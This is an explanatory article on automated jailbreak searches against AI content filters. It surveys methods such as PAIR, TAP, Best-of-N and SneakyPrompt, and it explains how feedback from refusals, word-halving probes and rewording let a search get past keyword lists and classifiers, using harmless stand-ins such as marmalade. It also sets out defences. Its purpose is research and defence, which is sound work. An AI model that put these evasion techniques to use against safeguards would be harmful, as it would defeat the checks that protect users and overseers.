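# Automated Jailbreak Search Against AI Content Filters, and the Defences Tested Against It

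## What is an automated jailbreak search, and what does it attack?

An automated jailbreak search uses a computer program to find inputs that defeat an AI system's safeguards. Such an input, called a jailbreak, gets the system to produce content the safeguards exist to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. People also look for jailbreaks by hand. In an automated search, the program sends a prompt, records whether the system answered, refused or blocked it, then changes the prompt and tries again, for as long as its operator can afford to continue.

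An automated jailbreak search attacks the whole system under test, which usually includes more than a single AI model. Companies that sell access to models surround them with content filters, which are components outside the model that allow or block a prompt or an output. They also keep records that can lead them to close an account. Tests differ in how many of these protections they include. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that September, covers some jailbreak tests of the model alone, without the filters that protect it in public use, and others of the model and its safeguards together. A result from testing the model alone is weak evidence of how hard the full product is to break.

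The attacker in a jailbreak search is a user who wants prohibited content. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which a third party tries to misdirect a model by planting an instruction in material it will process, such as an email or a web page. The victim is then normally the user.

### One request through a chat system

Suppose a provider has forbidden all help with making marmalade, and a user asks its chatbot for a recipe. An input filter may check the request first. The simplest kind is a keyword blacklist, which blocks any text containing a listed word or phrase. Rewording the request can often get past it. Leading AI companies now use classifiers, trained models that estimate whether text or an image is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One checks the model's input and the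 other checks its output.

When a classifier flags a request, the system can change the model's answer instead of blocking it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "response steering", in which a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware and the system adds instructions to Claude's system prompt.

If the marmalade request gets past the input filter, it reaches the model, which has its own safety training. The model may refuse or answer only in part, perhaps giving the history of marmalade but no recipe. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two layers are less likely to fail on the same prompts.

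The model's answer then has to pass an output filter. Chatbots generate text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and display it as they go, so a filter that needed the complete answer would make users wait. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built estimates at every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once that estimate crosses a threshold. The system's security also depends on how its parts are connected. In their human tests, one participant seemed to have broken the system, but the cause was an implementation error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

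OpenAI's arrangement for Astra has more stages. A fast classifier scans every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks. Anything it flags goes to a slower reasoning model, which identifies the response's threat category and blocks high-risk responses. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. A suspicious pattern pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. By contrast, Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a single classifier that replaced separate input and output classifiers. It checks each output alongside its prompt, since an answer that looks innocent alone may be harmful as a reply to a particular prompt.

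The last layer analyses past interactions. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to identify jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. It also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for signs of misuse that no single exchange would reveal. At OpenAI, an account that reaches a risk threshold may go to closer automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions notifying the police in egregious cases. An automated search is easier to detect this way than a single lucky prompt because it leaves a record of many failed attempts.

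Users of the same product don't all face the same defences. Anthropic lets some users work without output blocking. OpenAI gives vetted biologists and security researchers wider access through dedicated programmes, and according to *Path to Astra* (2026), it applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it judges to be higher risk. The defences an attacker faces can therefore change during a search if the search raises the account's risk rating.

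### Image generators

An image generator takes a description and returns a picture, so a filter can examine the description, the picture, or both. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) knew of no existing taxonomy of these filters and proposed one with three types in *SNEAKYPROMPT*.

A text-based filter checks the prompt. It may match words against a list of banned words, block a prompt whose embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) is too close to that of a banned word, or use a trained classifier. An image-based filter examines the finished picture, typically with a classifier trained on images labelled acceptable or unacceptable. If the provider has banned cats, for example, an image-based filter can catch a cat in the picture even when the prompt didn't mention one.

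The third type, which Yang and colleagues call text-image-based, combines the two. Their example is the open-source generator Stable Diffusion. Its filter converts each generated picture into an embedding *u* and compares it with stored text embeddings *v* for 17 unsafe concepts. It measures cosine similarity, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is higher when the two embeddings point in closer directions. The filter flags a picture as sensitive if it is too similar to any of the 17 concepts.

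Commercial products now stack these checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks the request against policy before the generator receives it. A second model, which processes both text and images, then checks everything the user has supplied, including any photograph to be edited, and later checks the finished image before the user sees it. For biological risks, OpenAI also conducts offline reviews and suspends accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. Much of this is automatic because no human staff could look at every image. People were creating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools by November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Because the checks are automatic, a program can request decisions from them repeatedly.

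### Refusals and blocks

The marmalade enthusiast gets no recipe from either a refusal or a block, but the two have different causes. The model itself produces a refusal, which the user sees as ordinary prose, often with an explanation or an alternative. A block comes from a separate filter and tends to look like a fault. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, a developer who had asked for six images received none, and the error message said the request "was rejected by the safety system". Other image generators return a plain black picture. A search program can use the difference between a refusal and a block as a hint about which layer stopped the prompt.

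Published usage is looser than this. OpenAI calls the policy check before image generation "upstream refusals", but a component outside the image model makes the decision, so it is a block. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested Astra, counts full blocks together with answers that its graders judged to contain nothing substantial. Counting them together is reasonable if the only question is whether harmful content got out, but it is less helpful to an engineer who needs to know which layer to repair.

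An attack can also fail in a third way, when the system answers harmlessly. A prompt might pass every filter in the cat-free image generator but produce a picture of an empty sofa. Yang and colleagues therefore count a prompt as successful only if it gets past the filter and the resulting image resembles what the original, blocked prompt would have produced. OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 likewise count safe pictures separately from blocked ones.

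### The terms of a test

Most research on automated search assumes black-box access, meaning that the attacker sees only what the target returns, not the model's weights (its learned parameters) or the filters' internal scores. The attacker that Yang and colleagues describe can submit any prompt, gets back either a picture or a notice that the prompt was blocked, and pays for each query. Authorised testers often have more access. OpenAI gave outside firms "grey-box" access to Astra, with feedback on decisions at different stages of the defences, and much of its internal testing used the model's chain of thought (its written intermediate reasoning) and the confidential safeguard policies. This extra access makes weaknesses easier to find and fix, but it also makes the effort these testers need a poor guide to what an outsider would need.

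The query budget is the number of prompts an attacker may send in a test. A larger budget makes defence harder, because the defender has to succeed every time. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, a model facing *n* attempts passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. If each attempt had an independent probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, that is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Attempts in a real search are not independent, since the program uses earlier results to choose later prompts, so the formula is only a rough guide to how the chance of success rises with more attempts.

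The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which an attack succeeds within its query budget. If a program tries to extract answers to 50 forbidden questions, with up to 100 prompts for each, and succeeds on 10 questions, its success rate is 20%. The same program might score far lower with five prompts per question, so the rate means little without the budget.

A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than an occasional success. Sharma and colleagues add that it must work reliably and draw out highly detailed, specific information, and that the strategy can be automated. They reason that a non-expert attempting a complex scientific process needs help with many separate steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an occasional leak is of limited use. OpenAI similarly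 argues that someone trying to cause severe biological harm would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it is less concerned about one response that gets past one layer of defence.

A system that blocked everything would score very well on all of these measures, so they need to be read alongside the false positive rate, the share of harmless traffic that a defence wrongly blocks. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effect on ordinary users from real traffic on Claude's website, where the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. This figure is approximate, because some of those requests may have been rightly refused. At 4 billion pictures a week, even a filter that wrongly stopped one harmless picture in a thousand would stop around 4 million.

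### Who runs the searches

Developers run automated jailbreak searches to find failures before anyone else does. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained it against a set of defender models, rewarding the attacker for causing failures and the defenders for resisting while still completing their tasks. Most of that training concerned prompt injection, but OpenAI has also used GPT‑Red to write jailbreaks. Each successful attack reveals a weakness and supplies an example for training the next model. Automated testing can require a lot of computation. One measured part of Astra's took an estimated 200,000 hours of GPU time, not counting the attackers' own computation.

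Government testers want an independent estimate of how much protection the safeguards provide. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes staff working in partnership with the companies and posing as attackers. It measures a defence by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Academic researchers want results that others can check and methods they can compare. Yang and colleagues released their search program openly and judged it partly by how few queries it needed.

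Malicious users want the content itself, and one working prompt may be enough for them. They have no reason to publish, so much less is known about how they work. In its threat model, OpenAI expects people seeking biological or chemical help to engage in "persistent probing", but this is not a report of a search it has observed.

None of these groups needs a black-box search to break an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A person who runs the model on their own computer can switch off its filters, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques also remove trained-in refusals cheaply. The developer cannot patch a weakness in copies it no longer controls. Early evidence suggests that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from acquiring a dangerous ability, though the institute considers it unclear how well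 this works in practice. If a company hosts an open-weight model behind its own filters, however, customers trying to get past those filters must again send prompts and see what gets through.

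## How does a program learn from being refused?

A jailbreak search runs in a loop. After each response, the program scores the attempt, keeps whatever seemed to help and proposes the next prompt. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) built the loop from language models. One model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded) scores the exchange. If the attempt failed, the first model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, and writes another prompt.

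A search program makes progress only if it can tell which failed attempts came closer to working. Suppose it asks the marmalade-free chatbot for a recipe and the input filter blocks the request. The program rewords it, and this time the model itself refuses. The second attempt also failed, but it got past the filter, so the program can keep the new wording and work on the model's refusal.

### What the program can observe

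The simplest feedback a program can get is whether its prompt was allowed or blocked, with no reason given. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who gets only this signal, which carries at most one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) per query.

A program can learn more from a refusal that includes reasons. An Azure OpenAI error message posted on Microsoft's technical community site names the blocklist that the prompt matched and lists results for several other categories, such as hate and self-harm. Such a message helps a developer whose own blocklist is too broad, but it also shows someone probing the system which component stopped them.

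A graded score shows how close an attempt came to passing the filter. Microsoft's *Content filtering* documents four severity levels, from safe to high, which the service can return to customers as annotations. If rewording a prompt lowers its severity from high to medium, the prompt is closer to passing, even if the filter still blocks it.

Attackers can also build their own graded score when the target doesn't return one. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes scoring attempts from 0 to 1, with different scores for a block at the input and a refusal by the model behind it, so the attacking program gets credit for getting past the input check even if the model then refuses.

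### Guessing a number

The number of queries a program needs depends heavily on the kind of feedback it gets. Suppose it has to find a hidden whole number from 1 to 1,024. If it learns after each guess whether the number is higher than the guess, it can halve the range every time, leaving 512 candidates after one query, 256 after two and one after ten. If it learns only whether the guess was right, it can do no better than try the numbers one by one, which takes about 512 queries on average. If it learns how far off the guess was and in which direction, it needs at most two queries. For example, if it guesses 1 and learns that this is 700 too low, it can guess 701 next.

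"Higher or lower" and "right or wrong" are both two-way answers, but they rule out different numbers of candidates. "Higher" eliminates half of them and carries a full bit of information. The first "wrong" eliminates only one candidate in 1,024, and the first right-or-wrong answer carries only about 0.011 bits on average. For the same reason, an allow-or-block signal can be nearly useless to an attacker or quite useful, depending on how predictable the answers are. Sabolić and colleagues ran two searches that used only this signal against a classifier that judged each query separately. The searches got 77% and 80% of the test requests past the classifier, though the researchers checked only whether it allowed a request, not whether a model would have answered it.

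Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turned this reasoning into a formula. If each reply leaks at most *I* bits about the property the attacker wants to learn, reducing the chance of failure to *ε* takes at least log₂(1/*ε*) / *I* queries. For a 1% chance of failure, the minimum is 7 queries at one bit each, or 665 at a hundredth of a bit. In their tests on seven models, attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full written reasoning needed a few dozen.

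The inverse relationship held only for attacks that used the replies to choose their next prompts. Attacks that kept paraphrasing without regard to the replies needed far more queries, and extra disclosure didn't help them in the same way. This is good evidence that the feedback reduces the number of queries an attack needs. The formula is less useful for setting a safe query limit. It simplifies a real search by treating an attack as a series of measurements of one hidden property, and the jailbreak tests counted as a success any reply that a moderation classifier flagged.

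### When every attempt fails alike

Someone guessing a number from a list can try every number, even if the only feedback is "wrong". A program can't try every possible prompt, so it needs some indication of which attempts came closer to working, and it gets none if they all fail in the same way.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, encountered this problem while training a language model to write prompt injections. Their training method compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces whatever distinguished the successes from the failures, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If each of *K* attempts succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*. With ten attempts per group, 89% of groups contain both at a 20% success rate, but only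 1% do at a 0.1% success rate.

When the researchers trained their attacker directly against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, it found no successes to learn from and finished at 0%. After it had learned enough from other targets to succeed occasionally, training raised its success rate within ten attempts to 93.8% against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. The 0% result was therefore weak evidence of how secure the two models were. A defender who sees an automated search fail completely should ask whether the search had any signal to learn from.

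Defenders can sometimes remove the feedback a search learns from. When Sabolić and colleagues added a defence that grouped similar queries and blocked whole groups, the same two searches soon had every query blocked, and their success rates fell to 0% and 9%. Searches adapted to that defence did get through.

### How much should a refusal explain?

An obvious defence is to make all refusals identical. The system in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) always returns the same refusal to avoid giving attackers useful information. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails also returns a fixed message, written by the customer who runs the application.

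Refusing without explanation also hurts honest users. A factory buyer who asks for the price of a gas-detection tube and gets a bare error can't tell whether to rephrase the request, give up or report a fault. People also dislike flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants evaluated responses to 3,840 queries. Answers that gave general information but left out actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. But a search program can use these partial answers to tell which wording got the most out of the model.

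*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for AI agents, models that act through software tools. A guardrail checked each proposed action, and the attacker could read its rejection messages. In one example, an agent reads a landlord's notice that raises the rent and also contains a planted instruction to pay a different account. If the guardrail explains that a new payee must appear in two transaction records, the attacker can forge the second record. If it replies that the user's request covers the amount but not the payee, the agent can correct the payment without the attacker learning of a condition to fake.

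When the guardrail gave the same fixed message for every refusal, attackers achieved 30.3% of their goals. When it explained its refusals, they achieved 39.3%, even though it had instructions not to reveal how it detected attacks. The explanations barely helped honest users. Under attack, the agent completed 60.1% of their tasks with explanations and 58.6% without. On another benchmark, where the attacker never read the messages, explanations raised attack success by only 1.5 percentage points, so most of the increase on the first benchmark probably came from attackers reading them.

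Man and colleagues then refined the guardrail's written guidance by running it repeatedly against an attacker that read every message. Attack success fell to 31.1%, close to the rate with the fixed message, and completion of honest tasks rose to 68.4%. In a separate test with a stronger guardrail model, changing only the messages raised completion from 60.1% to 86.1% without increasing attack success. So explanations need not help attackers, but a provider has to test them against an attacker who reads them. The result may not carry over to chatbots. The guardrail had a trusted record of what the honest user asked for, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so no such record exists.

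Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, suggest giving the attacker a false signal. When the model refuses, their system substitutes harmless text that looks like a successful jailbreak, so the attacking program's judge marks it as a success and the search stops. In one set of tests on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, this cut the success rate of Chao and colleagues' method from 58% to 1%. The defence depends on the attacker trusting an automatic judge, and a person reading the output might soon notice that it was useless. It would also treat honest users poorly when the model refused them by mistake, because they would get a convincing fake instead of a refusal.

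Providers can also limit the number of attempts. Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that doubling the information in each reply halves the number of queries an attacker needs. A provider that wants to explain its refusals more fully could in principle compensate with a tighter limit, as long as the attacker can't open more accounts.

### Four families of search

The four main families of automated search differ in how much they learn from each failure. All can work with black-box access. The success rates below for the first three come from tests on models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old.

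Repeated sampling doesn't use refusals to improve later attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to a request, such as altering its capitalisation, and sent up to 10,000 versions, stopping if a judge found a harmful answer. The method succeeded on 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.6% when the researchers asked once in plain text. It works because models' answers are partly random and small changes to a prompt alter the odds of a harmful answer. Successful prompts worked only about 20% of the time when the researchers sent them again.

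*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the number of attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ. Sending an identical prompt a thousand times to a system that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt. Researchers disagree about how fast success grows with the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues saw something like a power law, while *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the data do not follow a clean one. In a provider's logs, Best-of-N appears as hundreds or thousands of near-copies of one request.

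In Chao and colleagues' method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a second language model rewrites the prompt using the target's full reply and the judge's verdict. With at most 90 queries per request, PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4, taking about 24 queries per success, but it never succeeded against Claude 2. An earlier method that required the model's weights used about 256,000 queries per request.

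It is less clear how much learning from refusals helped PAIR. Zhao and colleagues say that first attempts rarely succeeded and credit later successes to what the attacker learned. But Chao and colleagues found that runs succeeded most often on the first or second query. Longer runs brought diminishing returns, and in very long ones the attacking model got stuck repeating itself. Much of PAIR's advantage may have come from starting over many times with a model that writes fluently. In logs, a PAIR attack appears as a few dozen readable prompts with the same aim but different wording, each sent as a new conversation.

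*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a branching search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacking model writes several variations on each surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before the program sends the rest to the target. After the target replies, the program keeps only the highest-scoring prompts. TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 for PAIR in the same test. Without branching, TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Pruning mainly saved queries, and the search needed nearly twice as many without it.

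TAP's results also weaken the case for graded scores. When the researchers replaced the evaluator's fine scale with a yes or no, success went from 84% to 86%, with about the same number of queries. The attacking model could still see its past attempts, which may have made the finer score redundant. The evaluator's accuracy mattered far more. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the evaluator, success dropped to 4%, because it often mistook failed attempts for successes and ended the search early. In logs, TAP leaves several groups of related prompts that descend from shared earlier prompts. The logs understate how much searching took place, because TAP discards some drafts before they reach the provider.

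Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacking model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the kinds of prompt that earned a reward. What it learns on one request can help with the next. Training is harder for long conversations. *There are Levels to It* (2025) explains that the reward arrives only at the end of the dialogue, so the training method has to work out which earlier messages deserve credit. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with tree search, and warns that an attacker can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the target's weaknesses. Defenders use reinforcement learning too. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender against each other, much as OpenAI did with GPT‑Red.

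During training, this approach can generate a very large number of queries, in groups that pursue the same goal by different means. Once trained, an attacker may need only a few prompts, and it may have been trained on someone else's system. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained against Terra succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, a model it had never encountered. Luna's provider would have seen only those attempts, not the training queries.

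### What a mutation changes

Any method of choosing the next prompt has to alter the last one without losing its purpose, and such a change is called a mutation. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *DoubtProbe* that many black-box jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and reorganise the information that expresses it. The table groups mutations by what they alter, using marmalade in place of the forbidden subject.

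| What changes | Harmless illustration | Kind of defence able to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Odd capitals or swapped letters in "marmalade" | A filter that detects improbable text |
| Wording | "Orange preserve" instead of "marmalade" | A classifier that judges meaning |
| Context | The request sits inside a story or a piece of code | A check on the request's structure, or a classifier that reads the answer |
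| Division over several turns | Separate questions about fruit, sugar and boiling | A defence that reads the whole conversation, or links separate ones |

A defence that detects one kind of change to a prompt may miss another. Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable. With the open-weight model Vicuna as the target, the filter cut the success rate from 56% to 3% for an attack that produces strings of gibberish, but only from 88% to 81% for PAIR, which writes readable prompts. The filter worked better against PAIR when the target was GPT-3.5, cutting its success rate from 51% to 17%, so fluent wording doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed.

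Changes of context are harder to catch because they can mislead the defence in the same way as the target. A model that judges a prompt's intent may accept the fictional framing written for the chatbot, while a classifier trained on known attacks may not recognise a new framing. DoubtProbe adds a structural check that converts the request into a structured summary, reconstructs the request from that summary alone and looks for anything missing, on the theory that a disguised request will lose content in the process. Combined with a direct check of the prompt's meaning, this reduced the success rate of a set of code-based attacks from 15.2% to 0.1%, and that of a more general set of jailbreaks from 29.3% to 10.0%. The false positive rate was about 2% on each of two sets of harmless requests.

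When an attacker divides a request over several turns, each message can look innocent, but the answers still have to contain what the attacker wants. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1 mini, a multi-turn attack succeeded on 60% to 78% of requests, depending on the benchmark, when the filter checked the input, and on 8% to 26% when it checked the output. The output filter's advantage was much smaller against an attack that used single prompts, which still succeeded on 44% to 49% of requests. Output filters can also miss a divided request if the attacker collects the pieces in separate conversations, since no single answer then contains enough to look harmful.

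## Why do keyword blacklists fail?

A keyword blacklist checks whether a text contains a listed string or matches a listed pattern, such as one that covers both "color" and "colour". It compares only characters, so it can't tell what the text means. A harmful request can therefore get through if it matches no entry on the list, and the filter will block a harmless request that does match one.

### 729 ways to write "banana"

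Suppose a provider forbids its chatbot to discuss bananas and puts "banana" on a blacklist. To a computer, an ordinary "a", an accented "á" and the identical-looking Cyrillic letter are three different characters. If each of the word's six letters has three forms that the model can still read, there are 3^6 = 729 spellings, and the blacklist contains only one. If the user can also put a full stop in any of the five gaps between letters, there are 729 × 2^5 = 23,328.

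A blacklist doesn't need a separate entry for each of the 729 spellings of "banana". Text normalisation converts a text to a standard form before the filter checks it, for example by removing accents and replacing look-alike characters, so the single entry "banana" catches them all. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) describe an elaborate version they built to detect prompt injections. Their rule engine replaces look-alike characters, decodes several common encodings and then checks four versions of each text against 93 patterns.

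Normalisation can also create false matches. A filter that deletes spaces to catch words written with gaps turns "urban analysis" into "urbananalysis", which contains "banana".

A bigger limitation is that normalisation can only undo changes that follow a rule, such as variant spellings, and descriptions don't follow one. If "banana" is blocked, a user can ask about "the fruit that comedians slip on" or "the main ingredient of a split", or use the Spanish word. Adding "yellow fruit" to the list will block questions about lemons and still miss "curved fruit". The chatbot can interpret all of these. An attacker needs wording that the model can interpret and the filter can't match, and the range of such wording grows as models improve.

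### Harmless text that matches

In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the town's name contains an obscenity. The banana filter similarly blocks mentions of the pop group Bananarama. Matching only whole words would fix that, but the filter would then miss "bananas" until someone added the plural, and it would still block a history student's question about a banana republic. The provider could exempt texts that contain "banana republic", but then any user could get past the filter by adding that phrase to a request for bananas.

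*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a keyword list that produced both false positives and false negatives. The researchers used it to score how harmful a model's answers were in experiments with harmful training data. The score ignored word boundaries, so "harm" matched "harmless" and "drug" matched "drugstore". A refusal that called the request harmful and illegal scored 30, while a dangerous answer that used none of the listed words scored 0. The harm score could therefore fall after a successful attack, because the model had stopped refusing and no longer used words such as "harmful" and "illegal".

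How often a list blocks harmless text depends on its entries and on what people write. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) tested defences meant to stop a model from revealing a password. With GPT-4o-mini, the two set-ups that included a simple substring check wrongly blocked 2.2% and 2.4% of ordinary users' prompts, while the three without one wrongly blocked at most 0.3%.

Longer blacklists block more harmless prompts. If a list has 1,000 entries and each appears in one of every 100,000 harmless prompts, the list can block up to 1% of harmless traffic. A defender who adds an entry after every evasion will gradually block more innocent users.

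### What a search program learns from a list

A person trying synonyms may eventually get past a blacklist, but a program can search systematically, because a blacklist always gives the same result for the same text and one query shows whether that text will pass. Filters in public use can be just as predictable. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited the automatic chat filter on the streaming site Twitch. The filter blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the auditors mixed in 100 harmless ones.

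Each block also helps the program find the listed word. Suppose the banana filter blocks a 16-word prompt with one listed word in it. The program can send the first eight words alone to learn which half contains it, then keep halving the candidates with each query. Four queries identify the word, and the program can then replace only that word. This search is harder to use against a classifier because the classifier's verdict can depend on how the words combine, so each half of a prompt might pass even though the whole does not.

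The list also stays the same until somebody edits it, so a wording that gets past it will keep working until then, including for anyone else who obtains a copy of that wording.

Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 how quickly a program could exploit all this. Their program, SneakyPrompt, replaced the words most likely to have triggered a block. It chose the substitutes by reinforcement learning, penalising those that the filter blocked and scoring the rest by how well the resulting picture matched the original request. The researchers started with 200 prompts for violent or sexual pictures and tried to get them past several filters attached to Stable Diffusion, and past the undisclosed filter of OpenAI's DALL·E 2. They also tested a filter that banned cats and dogs, which is not in the table, so that they would have harmless pictures to publish.

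| Filter | Original prompts it blocked | Searches that got through | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Text classifier | 94% | 78.8% | 19.7 |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 63% | 100% | 9.5 |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 17.2 |
| Image classifier using embeddings | 82% | 100% | 22.3 |
| DALL·E 2's filter | 100% | 57.2% | 24.5 |

The keyword list was by far the easiest filter to beat, even though it blocked every prompt in its original wording. On a static test, which uses only prompts fixed in advance, it would have looked better than the text classifier.

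The figure of 2.3 queries probably understates the work an outsider would have faced. In Yang and colleagues' first description, the program chose which words to replace by consulting the same public word list that the filter used. An attacker without the list would first have to discover its entries, though the 16-word example shows that this need not take long.

Keyword lists also can't be tightened by adjusting a threshold, as a classifier can. On a scale from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 blocked, the text classifier gave the original prompts an average of 0.976 and the successful rewrites 0.482. A slightly stricter threshold would have caught many of the rewrites, but it would also have produced more false positives. The keyword list gave the originals 1 and the rewrites 0, so its operator can't tighten it without knowing which strings to add.

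The researchers also tried blocking every prompt that contained a non-English word, but this didn't help much. The average number of queries needed to get past the keyword list rose to 4.5, and every search still succeeded. Prompts that had passed the list once passed every time the researchers reused them. The image filters for violent and sexual content stopped about 30% of reused prompts, because the generator produces a different image each time.

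Much of SneakyPrompt's speed came from learning from feedback. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, it needed 9.5 queries on average, compared with 1,094 for a brute-force search that didn't learn. All these counts are for filters from 2023 and are a poor guide to how many queries a current commercial image generator would withstand, though keyword lists still work the same way.

### Lists and classifiers on the same data

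A keyword list can still beat a trained classifier on fixed prompts. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,432 prompts for risky pictures in 14 categories, from weapons to copyrighted cartoon characters. With no filter, an early version of Stable Diffusion produced a risky picture for 79.0% of prompts, averaged across the categories. A keyword list cut this to 11.9%. A text classifier cut it only to about 25%, based on the results for each category, which don't match the paper's printed average of 17.0%. Combining the list with the classifier and two image filters cut it to 8.9%.

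However, the test favoured the list. The researchers wrote the list for this collection of prompts because existing lists missed too much, and they had edited the prompts to state their subject clearly. About two thirds of the list's lead over the classifier came from logos and cartoon characters, which the classifier wasn't designed to detect. The collection also contains only risky prompts, so the test can't measure how many harmless ones the list would have blocked.

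The list did much worse once attackers could change the prompts. An attack that replaced risky words with invented ones produced many risky pictures despite the list, but it did poorly against the text classifier, which could still detect the meaning. Attacks that used a language model to describe the subject indirectly, for example through metaphor, often got past the classifier.

*Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) compared a keyword filter with a classifier. The keyword filter missed 18.2% of harmful prompts, and the classifier missed 13.8%. The difference in false alarms was much larger. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the keyword filter wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless prompts and the classifier about 9%. The classifier was a general language model that labelled prompts "harmful" or "safe" without special training, so a purpose-built one might have done better.

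These results are reasonable evidence that the keyword filter raised more false alarms than the classifier, but poor evidence of exactly how many. The researchers say they used the same test set for both filters, yet their results imply about 1.2 harmless prompts for every harmful one in the keyword filter's test and slightly under one in the classifier's. Those ratios can't both be right if the test set was the same. The researchers also report almost perfect scores for their own system, which is another reason for caution.

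Adding an embedding model, which represents the meaning of text, doesn't automatically reduce false alarms. On a set of 5,000 texts, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that their 93-pattern rule engine wrongly flagged 6.05% of the harmless ones. A pipeline that included an embedding model flagged 11.70% if referrals to a human reviewer count as flags. If only outright denials count, it flagged 1.51%, but it was then sending 68.5% of all traffic to a person, which would be impractical for a service with millions of users. The pipeline also used a different set of rules, so the change in errors can't be attributed to the embedding model alone.

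Replacing a keyword blacklist with a language model removes string-matching errors but introduces others. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), GPT-4o judged whether harmless comments were toxic. It was less likely to flag comments without offensive terms, but these still made up about half of its false positives.

### What word lists are still good for

Word lists take very little computing power to run, and can take little to build. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of finding dangerous weapons information in a model's training data at Anthropic, and matching a list of names needed the least. *FLAME* (Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to generate messages on forbidden topics, turned them into a list of banned phrases, and checked the phrases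 against safe conversations to find those that caused false alarms. This took a few hours on one ordinary processor, without the specialised chips needed to train a large classifier such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

A blacklist is also readable, so if a customer complains about a block, an engineer can find the entry responsible and delete it. With a classifier, it may be hard to say why a particular text was blocked. And if a jailbreak text starts circulating online, the engineer can add a distinctive phrase from it to the list within minutes, well before anyone could retrain and test a classifier. This will stop people who paste the text unchanged, though a search program will soon find a variant.

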